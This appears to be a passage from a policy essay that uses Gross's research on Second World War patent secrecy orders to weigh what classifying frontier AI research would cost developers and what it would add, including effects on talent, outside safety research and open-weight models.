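The best data on how compulsory secrecy affects private research come from the Second World War. The Patent Office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders on patent applications and cancelled nearly all of those still in force on November 30, 1945. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, identified 8,475 of these applications in government records, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which the mass cancellation did not cover.

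Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret patents with open ones would be misleading. Gross instead used differences in how long patents were secret. Because the secrecy orders ended together, an application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from mid-1945 was secret for only a few months. For each year, he compared secret patents with open ones in the same technical class, then checked whether the difference changed as the secrecy period got shorter. As a further check, he used 13,131 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open.

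To measure leakage, Gross took 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war and tracked their use in other patents and in books scanned by Google. Use of stems from secret and open patents followed similar paths until 1945, then use of those from secret patents jumped and stayed higher. He concludes that the secrecy orders kept sensitive technology out of public view.

They also held back later inventors. Among companies without wartime research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those from 1940, after adjusting for the trend in open patents. The difference came from citations in patents filed three or four years afterwards, and then faded. This suggests that some follow-up inventions were delayed or never made, but that people did not permanently forget the original ideas.

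To measure commercial use, Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 chemical terms from wartime patents. Terms from patents that officials had never reviewed appeared about 10% of the time. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 he found no significant difference between the two groups.

Companies that received many secrecy orders were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It came mainly from small companies and those without a wartime research contract. Contractors could ask permission to share their secret inventions, and Gross found no drop in later citations to those inventions. *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Gross 2019), an earlier version of the study, also found that fewer newcomers started patenting.

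The study is good evidence that a government can keep thousands of private inventions out of print for several years, and that even temporary secrecy does harm. It can't show whether foreign spies obtained the inventions, because Gross measured only words in print. Secrecy was also easier then because the country was at war, there was no internet, and every applicant had already described the invention to the government. AI researchers build on each other's work within months, so the two and a half years that secrecy added to the average early wartime application would probably do more damage today.

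### What secrecy would cost AI developers

The case for classification depends largely on whether it would slow foreign developers more than American ones. Nobody has measured how much it would slow either group. Suppose an American company is six months ahead and its foreign rivals keep up their pace. If secrecy slowed the company by 10%, it would lose a tenth of a month of its lead every month, and the rivals would catch up in five years. If secrecy slowed it by 25%, they would catch up in two. If losing access to American models slowed the rivals by 10% too, a 10% slowdown at home would leave the lead intact.

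Some slowdown seems certain, because background checks can take months or years. Dean Ball told AI Frontiers that top engineers who had to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. Nevo answers that the strictest rules would cover only small groups. That is a good answer for model weights, but it does not help much with the training recipe.

Excluding foreign-born staff could do even more harm. By one measure, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers took their first degree in China, and many of those at American companies could not get clearances. They might take what they know elsewhere. Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, lost his clearance in 1950, left for China in 1955 and led its missile programme. His case shows how much a single departure can matter, though not how many AI researchers would leave.

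There is a strong argument that classification would harm outside safety research, but very little data. The Stimson Center argues that a large and varied community of developers can find faults better than one company's staff. Classification would shut that community out and stop cleared staff from publishing any safety method that revealed how the model worked. The missing follow-up inventions in Gross's study are the nearest thing to a measurement of this loss, but the study covered patents for products and processes, not safety tests.

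Secrecy can also make governments worse at judging their rivals. In November 1945 Groves, who knew more about the American project than anyone, told the Senate that the Soviet Union would probably need 15 to 20 years to build an atomic bomb if it worked in complete secrecy. Two physicists with less access guessed five years in 1946, and it took under four. Groves mainly failed to foresee how hard Stalin would drive the Soviet economy, but Gordin also blames secrecy, which stopped American agencies from combining what they knew. If officials split AI research into separate secret programmes, they could easily underestimate China in the same way.

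Developers of open-weight models would lose the most. A company that sells access to its models could offer a weaker one to the public and reserve the classified one for government customers, but an open-weight developer could not release a classified model. The Stimson Center makes a plausible forecast that many developing countries will choose Chinese open models if American ones fall behind, because open models are cheap to adapt to local needs.

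Companies would lose sales abroad as well as at home. Gross mentions that National Cash Register risked losing its patent rights in Britain because an American secrecy order stopped it from pursuing its application there. The hacking model's maker could similarly lose customers to a foreign competitor.

Gross's results are also the best evidence that secrecy concentrates power. Small companies and those without government contracts were the ones that withdrew, and he notes that established companies may gain if secrecy keeps rivals from building on their work. An AI secrecy law would probably favour the few developers that already have staff with security clearances, secure buildings and government customers.

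### What only classification adds

Without a secrecy law, a company can still take most of the measures that protect it from spies and hackers. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government could help by letting more developers use its break-in tests and vetting programmes.

A licensing law could also stop distillation without classification, by forbidding open sales of the hacking model or limiting sales to customers whose identity the company has checked.

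Only classification would let the government restrict people who want to share information, because security standards protect information that its owner already wants to keep secret. Classification could stop a company from publishing its own methods and make it a crime for a former employee to explain them, even if nobody stole anything. If Congress copied the "born secret" rule, classification could also bind a professor who discovered the same methods independently.

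The value of controlling what Americans publish depends on how many of them want to publish something dangerous that is not already available abroad. The leading companies already keep their methods secret, so classification would matter much more if an American open-weight developer reached the frontier, or if a company that had fallen behind decided to publish its methods.
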